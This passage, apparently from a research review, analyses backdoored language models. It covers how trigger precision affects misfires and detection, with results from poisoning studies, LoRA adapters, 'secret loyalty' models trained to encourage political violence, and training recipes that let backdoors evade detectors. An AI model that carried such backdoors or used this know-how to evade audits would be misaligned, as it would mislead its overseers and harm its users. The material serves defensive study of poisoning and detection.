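| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | Collateral activation rate |
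| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

In this experiment, longer triggers misfired less and also worked slightly more often, so the attacker didn't have to trade precision against reliability. Most of the gain in precision came from adding the second word. Beyond three words, there were too few misfires to measure much further improvement, since 0.1% of the 5,000 test queries is only about five.

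However, general-purpose queries include few near misses, such as queries with four of a trigger's five words. The table therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that fires when a query contains most of the trigger but not all of it, as the film-review backdoor did.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of precision. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a phrase of three Latin-sounding words followed. Clean accuracy here is how often the model refuses when there is no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is how often it refuses when a similar-looking phrase replaces the trigger. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests, none of the requests without a trigger, and 7% of those with a similar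 phrase. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 when measured on requests without a trigger and 0.93 when measured on requests with a similar phrase.

A rate of 7% is far below what Yang and colleagues found for sentence triggers, even though the training data had no negative examples with similar phrases. There are two possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. The training data contained as many harmful requests with refusals as with compliance, which taught the model that a harmful request alone wasn't enough for it to comply. An unusual made-up phrase may also be easier to tell apart from similar phrases than an everyday sentence is.

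Ordinary training can also sharpen a backdoor after the attacker has finished. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues briefly trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on only poisoned text to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The model still never switched on ordinary prompts, but it sometimes switched after a phrase similar to the trigger. When they resumed training on clean text, the model quickly went back to ignoring similar phrases almost 100% of the time, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. As they point out, this helps an attacker who poisons the data early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to notice.

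### Comments and code structure

Precision may also depend on the type of trigger. A preprint posted in July 2026 compares two types in CodeGen-350M-mono, a small model that writes Python. Three triggers, which the preprint calls semantic, were fixed comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. The other five, which it calls syntactic, changed the code itself, for instance by renaming a variable or adding a line that does nothing. The payload was a line of malicious code. The experimenters trained LoRA adapters on datasets that were 1% to 20% poisoned, and most of the results below are for 5%.

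To see whether a model with several backdoors mixes them up, the preprint defines a trigger specificity index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average rate at which a trigger produces its own payload}}{\text{average rate at which it produces another trigger's payload}}$$

The ratio for the comments was 268 (89.3% divided by 0.33%). For the structural triggers it was 1.25 (29.2% divided by 23.4%), so the model barely distinguished between them.

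Some of the structural triggers shared a payload. The preprint argues that this makes its estimate of confusion conservative, but it should inflate the estimate, because a correct payload counts as a mix-up in four of the 20 pairs. The effect is small, since leaving those four pairs out raises the index only to about 1.3 if they behave like correct ones.

Competition between five backdoors in one adapter could explain the confusion, so the experimenters also trained models on one structural trigger each and tested them on the other four. Three of these models produced the payload on 42–55% of inputs with triggers they had never seen, compared with 45–63% of inputs with their own. The preprint concludes that they had learned something like "this code looks unusual". Two of the structural triggers were fixed lines of code, as constant as the comments, but models trained on them were just as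 indiscriminate, so fixed wording alone does not make a backdoor precise.

These results need some discounting:

- The preprint compares the 42–55% with a baseline of about 0.5–2%, which is the misfire rate of the comment models on clean code. The model with all five structural triggers misfired on 17.5% of clean prompts, so some of the apparent response to unseen triggers may be a tendency to produce the payload on anything.
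- The model trained on renamed functions almost never responded to other triggers, and the preprint attributes this to a distinctive trigger. But in the same test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, although the preprint elsewhere gives its success rate as 55.5%.
- All the models share one small base model, one programming language and one random seed. The preprint counts 61 of them, while the configurations it lists add up to 51.

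A high index doesn't mean high selectivity either, because the three comments were about unrelated things (security, speed and data types) and so were easy to tell apart. When the experimenters replaced a comment with an ordinary English sentence with a similar meaning, models that had not been trained on such sentences produced the payload 14.5–22% of the time. In models trained on all three comments, this rate rose from 8% at a poison fraction of 1% to 34% at a poison fraction of 20%.

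The preprint also compares both types of backdoor with a clean adapter. The comment backdoors differed most in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The structural backdoors differed mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. This would make sense if a precise trigger requires the model to look up a particular earlier phrase, while a vague one requires it only to detect that the text is generally unusual. The causal evidence is more limited. When the experimenters switched off the feed-forward part of one layer at a time, they found that each comment backdoor relied on a different set of layers, while the structural ones relied on overlapping sets. They did not switch off attention in the same way, so the claim about attention rests on the size of the weight changes.

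The broad contrast seems plausible to the extent that it matches the other studies, but one preprint with these problems can't establish how much of it would hold in larger models.

### Why triggers come out broader than intended

Training penalises a model only for mistakes on the examples it sees. Suppose every poisoned example contains the words A and B, and no clean example contains either. At least four rules then fit the data perfectly:

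1. Fire if A is present.
2. Fire if B is present.
3. Fire if either is present.
4. Fire only if both are present.

The attacker wants the backdoor to fire only on "A and B", but the training data fit "A", "B" and "A or B" equally well. The model tends to learn whichever rule is easiest to pick up, which may be a single word or something vaguer. Negative examples with only A rule out "A" and "A or B", and those with only B rule out "B" and "A or B".

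Even after training on negative examples, a model can still learn a broader trigger rule than intended. Huang and colleagues designed a backdoor to fire only when one trigger word appeared in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. Negative examples containing only one of the words taught the models to require both, but the backdoor still fired when both were in the same place, an arrangement that had never occurred in training. Huang and colleagues had to add negative examples with misplaced words as well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the position of a trigger hardly matters and that alternative trigger words can also activate a backdoor. Lelle's adapter also learned a rule that fit its training data but was too broad, and it responded to almost any RFC citation.

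A backdoor's precision also depends on how many poisoned and negative examples it is trained on. In one of Huang and colleagues' models, the instruction word alone set off the backdoor 35% of the time when there were half as many negative examples of each kind as poisoned ones, and about 3% of the time when the numbers were equal. The LLaMA-30B model misfired on 39% of one set of near misses at a poison fraction of 1%. Raising the fraction to 3%, and the number of negative examples in proportion, cut the misfire rate to 0.2%, below the clean model's error rate of nearly 2%.

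This precision may make the backdoor less reliable. The same model's attack success rate dropped from 97% to 50% at a poison fraction of 5%, then reached 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes overlearn the negative examples, so that the trigger words start to suppress the backdoor. The drop could also be an accident of one training run, but a smaller drop occurred in another model.

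The feature a model learns most easily may not be the one a person would notice most. Huang and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger combined a word with a red patch in an image. The patch alone almost never triggered it, but in some cases the word alone set it off more than 60% of the time.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out a very simple version of this learning process exactly. Their attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one class, shifts them by a distance $\alpha$ in some direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. Their classifier is a single artificial neuron,

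$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

where $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ are ordinary trained weights and $u$ is a direction that the neuron pays special attention to. If the neuron can't use such a feature, the shift needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If $u$ adapts to the data, the shift grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and a trigger about three times as strong is enough. The poisoned examples pull $u$ towards the trigger: when Seddik and Seddik trained all the weights together, $u$ reached 60–95% of the greatest possible overlap with it.

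They don't study near misses, but the formula suggests why a near miss can fire the backdoor. The squared term has no sharp cutoff. Ignoring noise, an input shifted 80% as far as a real trigger produces 64% of the trigger's response in that term. The training data contain clean examples with no shift and poisoned ones with the full shift, so they provide little information about where in between the payload should begin. A large language model is far more complicated than one neuron, so this only illustrates how a gradual response could arise.

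Yang and colleagues saw something similar in BERT's attention. In the backdoored film-review model, the last layer's attention concentrated on the trigger sentence, and part of that sentence also drew a lot of attention. In the version trained with negative examples, attention concentrated on one trigger word when all three required words were present, but looked like a clean model's when one was missing. The more selective model had therefore learned to detect the whole combination. Yang and colleagues suggest that such extremely concentrated attention could help a defender recognise triggered inputs.

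### The chance of finding a backdoor by accident

With three of the rates above, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one misfire in $n$ prompts, $1 - (1 - c)^n$, gives very different prospects:

| Collateral activation rate | Example | Chance of a misfire in 100 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5% | Structural code triggers | Over 99.9% | 16 |
| 2% | Comment triggers | 87% | 149 |
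| 0.1% | Agent triggers of four or five words | 9.5% | 2,995 |

For small $c$, the number in the last column is about $3/c$, so a backdoor that misfires a tenth as often takes ten times as much testing to find. A small test before release could easily miss a backdoor that misfires on 0.1% of queries, but that backdoor would misfire about 1,000 times over a million similar queries from users.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose a tester writes ten questions and rewords each of them ten times. If all versions of a question behave alike, the 100 prompts count as ten independent prompts, and the chance of at least one misfire at $c = 2\%$ falls from 87% to 18%. Running the same prompt repeatedly adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer.

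The choice of prompts can matter even more, because misfires cluster on prompts that resemble the trigger. In tests, the Llama model of Souly and colleagues misfired on 0% of harmful requests without a trigger, so a hundred more of those would probably produce no misfires. It misfired on 7% of requests with phrases similar to the trigger, so ten of those would have about a 52% chance of producing at least one. For the film-review backdoor, a single review that mentions watching the movie with friends would probably cause a misfire. Testers who don't know the trigger can't target similar phrases, but they can at least draw prompts from the setting in which people will use the model. Someone testing a film-review classifier on news articles might never set off that backdoor.

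A misfire also helps reveal a backdoor only if testers can tell it from an ordinary mistake. A line of malicious code is hard to dismiss as a mistake, but a wrong label on a film review looks like any other error. With negative examples, the film-review backdoor had a false triggered rate of 8.35%, while the clean model gave the same wrong label about 6.5% of the time on comparable inputs. To tell those rates apart reliably (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a tester would need about 3,000 suitable reviews for each model, as well as a clean model to compare with.

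## Experiments that vary precision and measure detection

Misfires give a defender something to find, but a backdoor that misfires less may not be harder for every detector to catch. A direct test would train two groups of models that differ only in selectivity and run the same detectors on both. Two studies from May 2026 come closest. Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples in a LoRA adapter's training data, which changed how broadly the backdoor fired. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained one model with negative examples and one without.

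### More poison, broader backdoor

Lelle added between 3 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones for training Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, and kept the number of training steps fixed. Each poisoned example was an attack prompt with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it and the label "benign". With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the trigger had no effect. With 15, the attack success rate averaged 31% over three training runs, and it rose to 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. It reached 100% with 25 and with 50, though Lelle trained only one adapter at each of those counts. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98% throughout.

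The misfire rates given earlier for different prefixes came from the adapter with 50 poisoned examples. Here they are next to those of adapters with fewer:

| Prefix | 5 poisoned examples | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trigger itself | 0% | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section | 0% | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section | 0% | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
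| Other authorities (ISO, OWASP and similar), with a section | 0% | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 0% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Other RFC citations worked about half as often as the trigger with 20 poisoned examples, and almost as often with 50. Citations of ISO, OWASP and similar authorities with a section number worked at most 20% of the time on average, and doubling the poisoned examples from 25 to 50 didn't raise that average. Lelle interprets this as the model first nearly memorising the phrase, then switching to the simpler rule "RFC plus a number" as the training signal gets stronger.

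A less interesting explanation fits about as well. The model may respond to any RFC citation from the start, but somewhat less strongly to unfamiliar ones. More poison would then strengthen both responses until both rates were near 100%, where any remaining difference would hardly show. The rates would converge even if the model had learned no new rule. The rate for other RFCs, as a share of the rate for the trigger, also fell before it rose (64%, 49%, 92% and 96%), and each column describes a single adapter. So the response did broaden to other RFCs, but the idea that the model memorised first and generalised later is only a guess.

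### Searching with a list of prefixes

Lelle's prefix-based detector has a second suspicion score besides the gap between the most effective prefix and the average. If $r_p$ is the share of attack prompts that the adapter calls harmless after prefix $p$, and the list has $m$ prefixes, the two scores are

$$\text{mean attack rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} r_p \qquad\qquad \text{outlier gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean attack rate}$$

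An adapter that always responds to one of 21 prefixes and never to the others has an outlier gap of 0.95 and a mean attack rate of 0.05. An adapter that always responds to all 21 has a gap of 0 and a mean of 1. The gap is therefore better for detecting narrow backdoors and the mean for detecting broad ones.

Lelle ran the main test, with its 30 poisoned adapters (15 to 24 poisoned examples each) and only four clean ones, on three lists of prefixes, which the study calls batteries. Recall here is the share of poisoned adapters that score above every clean one:

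| List of prefixes | Outlier gap: AUC | Outlier gap: recall | Mean attack rate: AUC | Mean attack rate: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full list of 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the exact trigger (20) | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation (15) | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

The list had no RFC citations, so the detector relied on the weaker response to citations of other authorities. One ISO citation worked 35–38% of the time on two strongly poisoned adapters, and random phrases contributed almost nothing.

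Every adapter that the shortest list missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Those backdoors are the narrowest in the test but also the weakest, with average success rates of about 31–56%. The misses therefore can't show whether narrowness or weakness made the backdoors harder to detect.

The thresholds are also fragile. The largest outlier gap among the four clean adapters was 0.025 on the second list, or about two of the 60 attack prompts for a single prefix. In a later experiment with 45 prefixes, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, so that threshold would have flagged it. The gap was probably larger because the highest of 45 rates tends to exceed the highest of 20. A defender who lengthens the list would therefore have to reset the threshold.

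The detector did work on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In a small test with the old threshold, it flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the one clean adapter. The larger model took fewer poisoned examples to backdoor. With ten, its attack success rate averaged 85%, while the smaller model's backdoor didn't work at all.

### The same amount of poison, different breadth

Two of Lelle's follow-up experiments come closer to separating breadth from strength, because the poison count stays at 25 while the breadth changes a great deal.

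In the first, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the same data as Qwen but learned a different rule, which was to respond to the word "per" at the start of the trigger. On the two adapters where the backdoor worked best, prefixes starting with "per" succeeded 84–90% of the time and other prefixes 6–10%. Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but it worked on 85–90% of attack prompts, apparently because its first token is also "per".

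The second experiment used Qwen 1.5B again, with a new trigger, a phrase claiming an administrator's authorisation. This backdoor was much narrower. On one adapter, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, versions with a different verb or last word worked 78% of the time, and the phrase in capitals worked 42% of the time. No other category of prefix worked more than about 3% of the time. Lelle can't yet explain why a model learns one word of a trigger in one case and most of the phrase in another.

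The last column below gives the outlier gap for lists that contain no RFC citations and, for the second trigger, no variants of that phrase either:

| Adapters with 25 poisoned examples | Attack success rate | What else sets off the backdoor | Outlier gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B, second trigger (three adapters) | 67–90% | Close variants of the phrase | 0.02–0.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RFC trigger (one adapter) | 100% | Most RFC citations | 0.32 |
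| Llama 1B, RFC trigger (the two strongest adapters) | 72–97% | Most prefixes starting with "per" | 0.60–0.61 |

The outlier gap failed for the second trigger, as the clean adapter's gap of 0.029 was higher than that of two of the three poisoned adapters. The mean attack rate did a little better. It was 0.008–0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one, and it flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, with the third right at the threshold. When the list included the second trigger and its variants, the gap rose to 0.6–0.8, so detection depended on guessing something close to the phrase.

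Strength alone doesn't explain this ordering. The third Llama adapter's backdoor worked only 27–30% of the time, yet its gap was 0.17. The strongest adapter with the second trigger worked 90% of the time and had a gap of 0.025. A weak, broad backdoor was easier to find than a strong, narrow one. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the trigger or the base model changes from row to row and the lists differ in length, and there are only a few adapters of each kind. Still, it is the best evidence in the study that breadth in itself helps a defender who searches by behaviour.

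### What the weights showed

A defender who reads the adapter's weights doesn't have to guess a prefix. The adapter changes 196 matrices in Qwen 1.5B. For each one, Lelle measured the size of the change $\Delta W_i$, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_i \rVert_F}{\sqrt{\text{rows}_i \times \text{columns}_i}}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so it is high when the adapter changed some matrices much more than others.

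At 1.5B, this score had an AUC of 1.000. It flagged every poisoned adapter in the main test, including those that the list without RFC citations had missed. Lelle tried 19 statistics, but the result is still unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering would put all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones only once in about 46,000 tries. But the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one.

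At 7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and none of the other 18 statistics reached 0.70. The average shift caused by poisoning was about four times the spread among clean adapters at 1.5B but only about a quarter of that spread at 7B, where the random training seed mattered more than the poison. On Llama 1B the statistic was close to useless (AUC 0.56), but the average size of the changes perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking two groups of three in the right order by luck, and there were 19 statistics to choose from. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has. A threshold set at rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them, including clean ones, at rank 32.

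It isn't clear that the statistic detects backdoors. The 1.5B adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, yet all three scored above the highest-scoring clean adapter in the main test. The one with 10 scored higher than the average adapter with 15 or 20, whose backdoors partly worked. So the statistic may instead reflect a few training examples whose labels clashed with the rest. Lelle's comparison group has no adapters trained on ordinary labelling errors, which might also produce high scores.

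The size of the changes was also a poor guide to where the backdoor operated. Within the feed-forward layers, one type of matrix grew most (by 2.9%). Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the outputs of the matrices that had grown most cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Replacing those of a type that had grown less (1.9%) cut it to 3%.

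Lelle suggests a link between how broad a backdoor is and how it changes the weights. On Qwen, where the RFC backdoor was fairly narrow, poisoning made the weight changes more uneven across matrices, while on Llama, where it was very broad, poisoning increased them more evenly. If that pattern held, a narrow backdoor would leave a concentrated trace, roughly as the second of the two intuitions predicts. The adapters with the second trigger would have been a natural test, since they had the narrowest backdoors in the study and used the same base model as the main test. But Lelle reports no weight statistic for them, so the study doesn't show whether the weights would have exposed the backdoors that the prefix search missed.

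### Adding negative examples

Lamerton and Roger changed selectivity more directly. They trained models to have a "narrow secret loyalty" to one politician, called the principal. The model encourages a user to take extreme, harmful action that would benefit the principal, but only if the user has already expressed extreme views that favour the principal. In this report's terms, the trigger is the combination of the user's views and the person they favour, and the payload is open-ended encouragement.

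The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds:

- Positive examples, in which both parts of the trigger are present and the model encourages the user.
- Wrong-condition negatives, which look similar but lack the condition about the user's views, and in which the model refuses.
- Wrong-principal negatives, in which the user is extreme but supports a different politician, and the model again refuses.

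Models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters all showed the payload in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. At 7B, Lamerton and Roger also trained a version on the positive examples alone:

| Measure at 7B | With negative examples | Positive examples only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 69.5% | 77% |
| Selectivity when the condition is absent | 98.5% | 78% |
| Selectivity when the principal is wrong | 100% | 81% |

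With 200 test conversations for each version, a difference this large in attack success rate would arise by chance about one time in 11, so the negatives may not have lowered the success rate at all. The gains in selectivity are far too large to be due to chance.

The 78% is an average over two very different sets. The version without negatives misfired on 5% of conversations with no extreme views and on 39% of those in which the user was extreme but opposed the politician. Among other politicians, one who resembled the principal set off the payload in 9 of 17 conversations, and a less similar one did so in none of 11. The model seems to have learned something like "extreme talk about this politician, or someone similar". These misfire rates are probably a little too high, because the language model that scored the conversations sometimes marked loyalty where human reviewers didn't. Lamerton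 and Roger estimate that the true misfire rate for other politicians might be 13% instead of 19%.

### Audits of the two versions

The audits gave the auditor more information at each level. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. The next levels added the idea of a secret loyalty, then either the activation condition or the principal, and finally both. One set of audits used fixed prompts that, for example, asked the model about its loyalties, supplied the start of its answer, or let it write both sides of the conversation. Another used Petri, an automated agent that plays the user in longer conversations.

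| What the auditor knew | Audit | With negative examples | Positive examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the principal nor the condition | Fixed prompts | 0% | 0% |
| The condition | Fixed prompts | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | Fixed prompts | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Both | Fixed prompts | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Both | Petri | 50% | 70% |

The fixed-prompt figures are shares of 150 responses at each level, and the Petri figures are shares of 20 conversations. Petri also did not bring out the loyalty in either version until it was given the principal's identity.

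With everything disclosed, Petri detected the behaviour more often in the less selective model. But with 20 audits of each version, a difference as large as 50% versus 70% would occur by chance about a third of the time. Detecting such a difference reliably would take over 90 audits of each. The results from the fixed prompts also point the other way. Some untrained models gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts too, including the 1.5B model, which did so in 70% of its Petri audits. The audits therefore don't establish whether selectivity made the model easier or harder to detect.

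Most auditors found nothing in the model that misfired on 22% of near misses. By the earlier formula for accidental discovery, ten such near misses would produce at least one misfire 92% of the time, compared with 14% for the more selective version. But most of the misfires came from conversations in which someone expressed extreme views about the politician who was the model's principal, and an auditor who doesn't know the principal has little reason to hold such a conversation. The negatives reduced misfires in conversations that most of the audits never reached.

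An audit can also miss a backdoor because the backdoor doesn't fire reliably. Even with everything disclosed, Petri set off the payload in only 40–70% of its conversations across the models trained on the original data. Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7B models on data with the poison diluted to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. These models had attack success rates of 56–65% on the standard test, but Petri set off the payload in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. The models had evidently learned to respond only to conversations like those in their training data, a narrower range than the attacker wanted. *BELT* (2023) describes the same tension in image classifiers, where a trigger that is too exclusive stops working after slight changes, and one that is too loose lets many other inputs set off the backdoor by accident.

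### Longer training, and the data itself

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model on a conventional backdoor, with one fixed sentence as the trigger and another as the payload. It reached a 100% attack success rate after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70–77%. They attribute the difference to the loyalty's more complex payload, but its trigger was also far more complex (a judgement about the user's views instead of a fixed sentence), so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

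The conventional backdoor's misfire rate peaked at 21% after about 1,000 examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. So once the backdoor worked, further training made it more selective, whereas Lelle's adapters became less selective on phrases chosen to resemble the trigger as Lelle added poisoned examples. These results are compatible because the experiments varied and measured different things. Lelle increased the number of distinct poisoned examples while holding the training steps fixed, and tested on those similar phrases. Lamerton and Roger trained for longer and counted misfires on inputs without the trigger.

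The checkpoints from that run would also be useful for testing detection, because the model, trigger and payload stay the same while selectivity rises from 79% to 99% after the backdoor is fully effective. Lamerton and Roger report no audits of these checkpoints.

They had more luck inspecting the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and rated how concerning each was on a scale of 1 to 5. Among those rated 5, the poisoned ones were:

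| Poison fraction | Poisoned, of those rated 5 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Precision fell because the samples contained less poison, while false alarms stayed at two per sample. The monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations, since samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 of them. An investigator needs to find only one, because there is no innocent reason for a training set to include an assistant encouraging political violence. But at the same false-alarm rate, a million conversations would include about 20,000 harmless ones with the top rating. The method also depends on the payload being blatant, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that attackers may be able to craft data that looks innocuous. They don't compare the monitor's precision with and without negative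 examples.

### Separating strength from breadth

Selectivity on near misses improves automatically when a backdoor gets weaker. If the trigger works at rate $a$, and near misses work at a fraction $b$ of that rate, then

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - ab$$

A backdoor that never fires has a selectivity of 1 and is no use to anyone. To see whether the model has become better at telling the trigger from its near misses, one has to look at $b$:

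| Model | $a$ | Near misses | Selectivity | $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lelle, 15 poisoned examples | 25% | Other RFCs | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Lelle, 50 poisoned examples | 100% | Other RFCs | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Lamerton and Roger, positives only | 77% | Condition absent | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Lamerton and Roger, with negatives | 69.5% | Condition absent | 0.985 | 0.02 |

In Lelle's adapters, most of the drop in selectivity comes from the fourfold increase in strength. At $b = 0.64$, even an adapter with a 100% success rate would have a selectivity of only 0.36. Varying the poison count therefore can't isolate the effect of precision on detection. Adding negative examples comes much closer to doing so, because it cut $b$ by a factor of more than ten and left $a$ nearly the same. But the negatives also gave the model thousands of demonstrations of refusing extremists, which could make it look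 safer in an audit for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In addition, each version was trained only once.

Lamerton and Roger used no weights or activations, so they didn't test whether extra precision leaves an internal trace. Some experiments that do use model internals include negative examples by default. Khilar, for instance, trained on decoy phrases paired with honest behaviour alongside the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained four backdoors, all with near-miss negatives. They then taught a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts and scored new prompts by the remaining difference between the two models' activations. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones,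 and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7.

This kind of inspection can evidently still detect a backdoor trained with negative examples. But all four backdoors had negative examples, so the results can't show whether these made the trace stronger or weaker. No published experiment appears to vary negative examples alone and measure detection from weights or activations. Such an experiment would need several training runs with and without negatives, matched for attack success rate, plus clean models trained on equally odd but harmless data. Comparing models from different studies is a poor substitute because, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues, how easily researchers can interpret a deliberately trained behaviour depends strongly on the training method.

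## Experiments that vary the training recipe

Lelle changed the contents of the training data, as did Lamerton and Roger. An attacker who runs the training can also change how intensively the model is trained on that data, which affects detection even when the trigger and payload stay the same.

### Gentle and aggressive training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in text classifiers at three levels of training intensity, their term for how closely a model fits its poisoned examples. The payload was a wrong label, and the trigger was a rare word, an ordinary sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

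The default recipe used settings typical of detection benchmarks such as TrojAI's and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. The gentle recipe had the same stopping rule but a lower poison fraction and a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the weights less. The aggressive recipe kept the default poison fraction, raised the learning rate and continued training long after the backdoor worked.

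Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion: they search for text that makes the model mislabel clean inputs, and they flag the model if the search succeeds. The third, a meta classifier, learns from other models. It had seen 100 of them, half with backdoors and all with default-style recipes, and it looks at summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the median and the largest value. The detectors caught these shares of the backdoored models:

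| Models and task | Detector | Default | Gentle | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-Base, hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| | Meta classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Base, film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| | Meta classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |
| Electra-Base, hate speech | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
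| | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| | Meta classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The RoBERTa figures are averages over the three triggers, and the Electra figures are for the sentence trigger only. On RoBERTa-Base, the gentle and aggressive recipes each lowered detection in 12 of 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Detection improved in some of the others. For example, with a rare word as the trigger on film reviews, PICCOLO detected 5% of the models trained with the default recipe and 93% of those trained with the aggressive one.

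The two unusual recipes seem to defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. Inversion starts from a guess and repeatedly makes the small change that most increases the chance of the payload. After gentle training, this search can still move towards the true trigger, but a detector might not recognise the trigger because its loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain of the payload label. This explanation may be incomplete, because 5.0 is oddly high for a backdoor that works at least 74% of the time, given that each success contributes at most 0.7. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat in a wide region around the trigger, so the search had no direction to follow.

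The meta classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights were much further from a clean model's than those of any backdoored model in its training data. Gently trained models looked much like default ones to the classifier, which is probably why it often still detected them.

The flat region may be a case where selectivity helps the attacker. Yan and colleagues expected aggressive training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger and not to its neighbours. But these neighbours are points in the space of numbers that represent words, and most of them correspond to no real text. Nobody tested these models on near misses, so the collateral activation rate could have changed substantially between recipes. Clean accuracy was 91–96% for the models in the table, about the same as for clean models, which rules out frequent misfires on ordinary text but little else.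 Lelle's adapters responded to more near misses as the poison count rose, so harder training may not always narrow a backdoor.

The attack success rate also varied. On RoBERTa-Base it was 74–91% for gentle models, 75–98% for default ones and 75–100% for aggressive ones. Weaker backdoors could explain some of the gentle models' success at evading detection, but the aggressive models had the strongest backdoors and often evaded detection too. In two other comparisons, the success rate hardly varied, but detection did. On Electra the success rate stayed between 96% and 100%, while PICCOLO's detection rate fell from 100% with the default recipe to about 20% with either of the others. With the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, all three recipes gave a 75% success rate, and the meta classifier caught 95% of the gentle models, 45% of the default ones and 33% of the aggressive ones. The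 recipe therefore affects detection independently of backdoor strength, though changing it doesn't always help the attacker.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained backdoored models to the meta classifier's training set. That would probably help, but the set should also include clean models trained just as aggressively. Otherwise the classifier might learn to flag aggressive training instead of backdoors. The study reports false-positive rates only for a standard TrojAI benchmark, where the detectors flagged 0–17% of clean models. It reports none for clean models trained with unusual recipes.

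*AuditBench* (2026), a test set of chat models with hidden behaviours, similarly reports that some training methods produced models that were consistently harder to audit than others. Many of the models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

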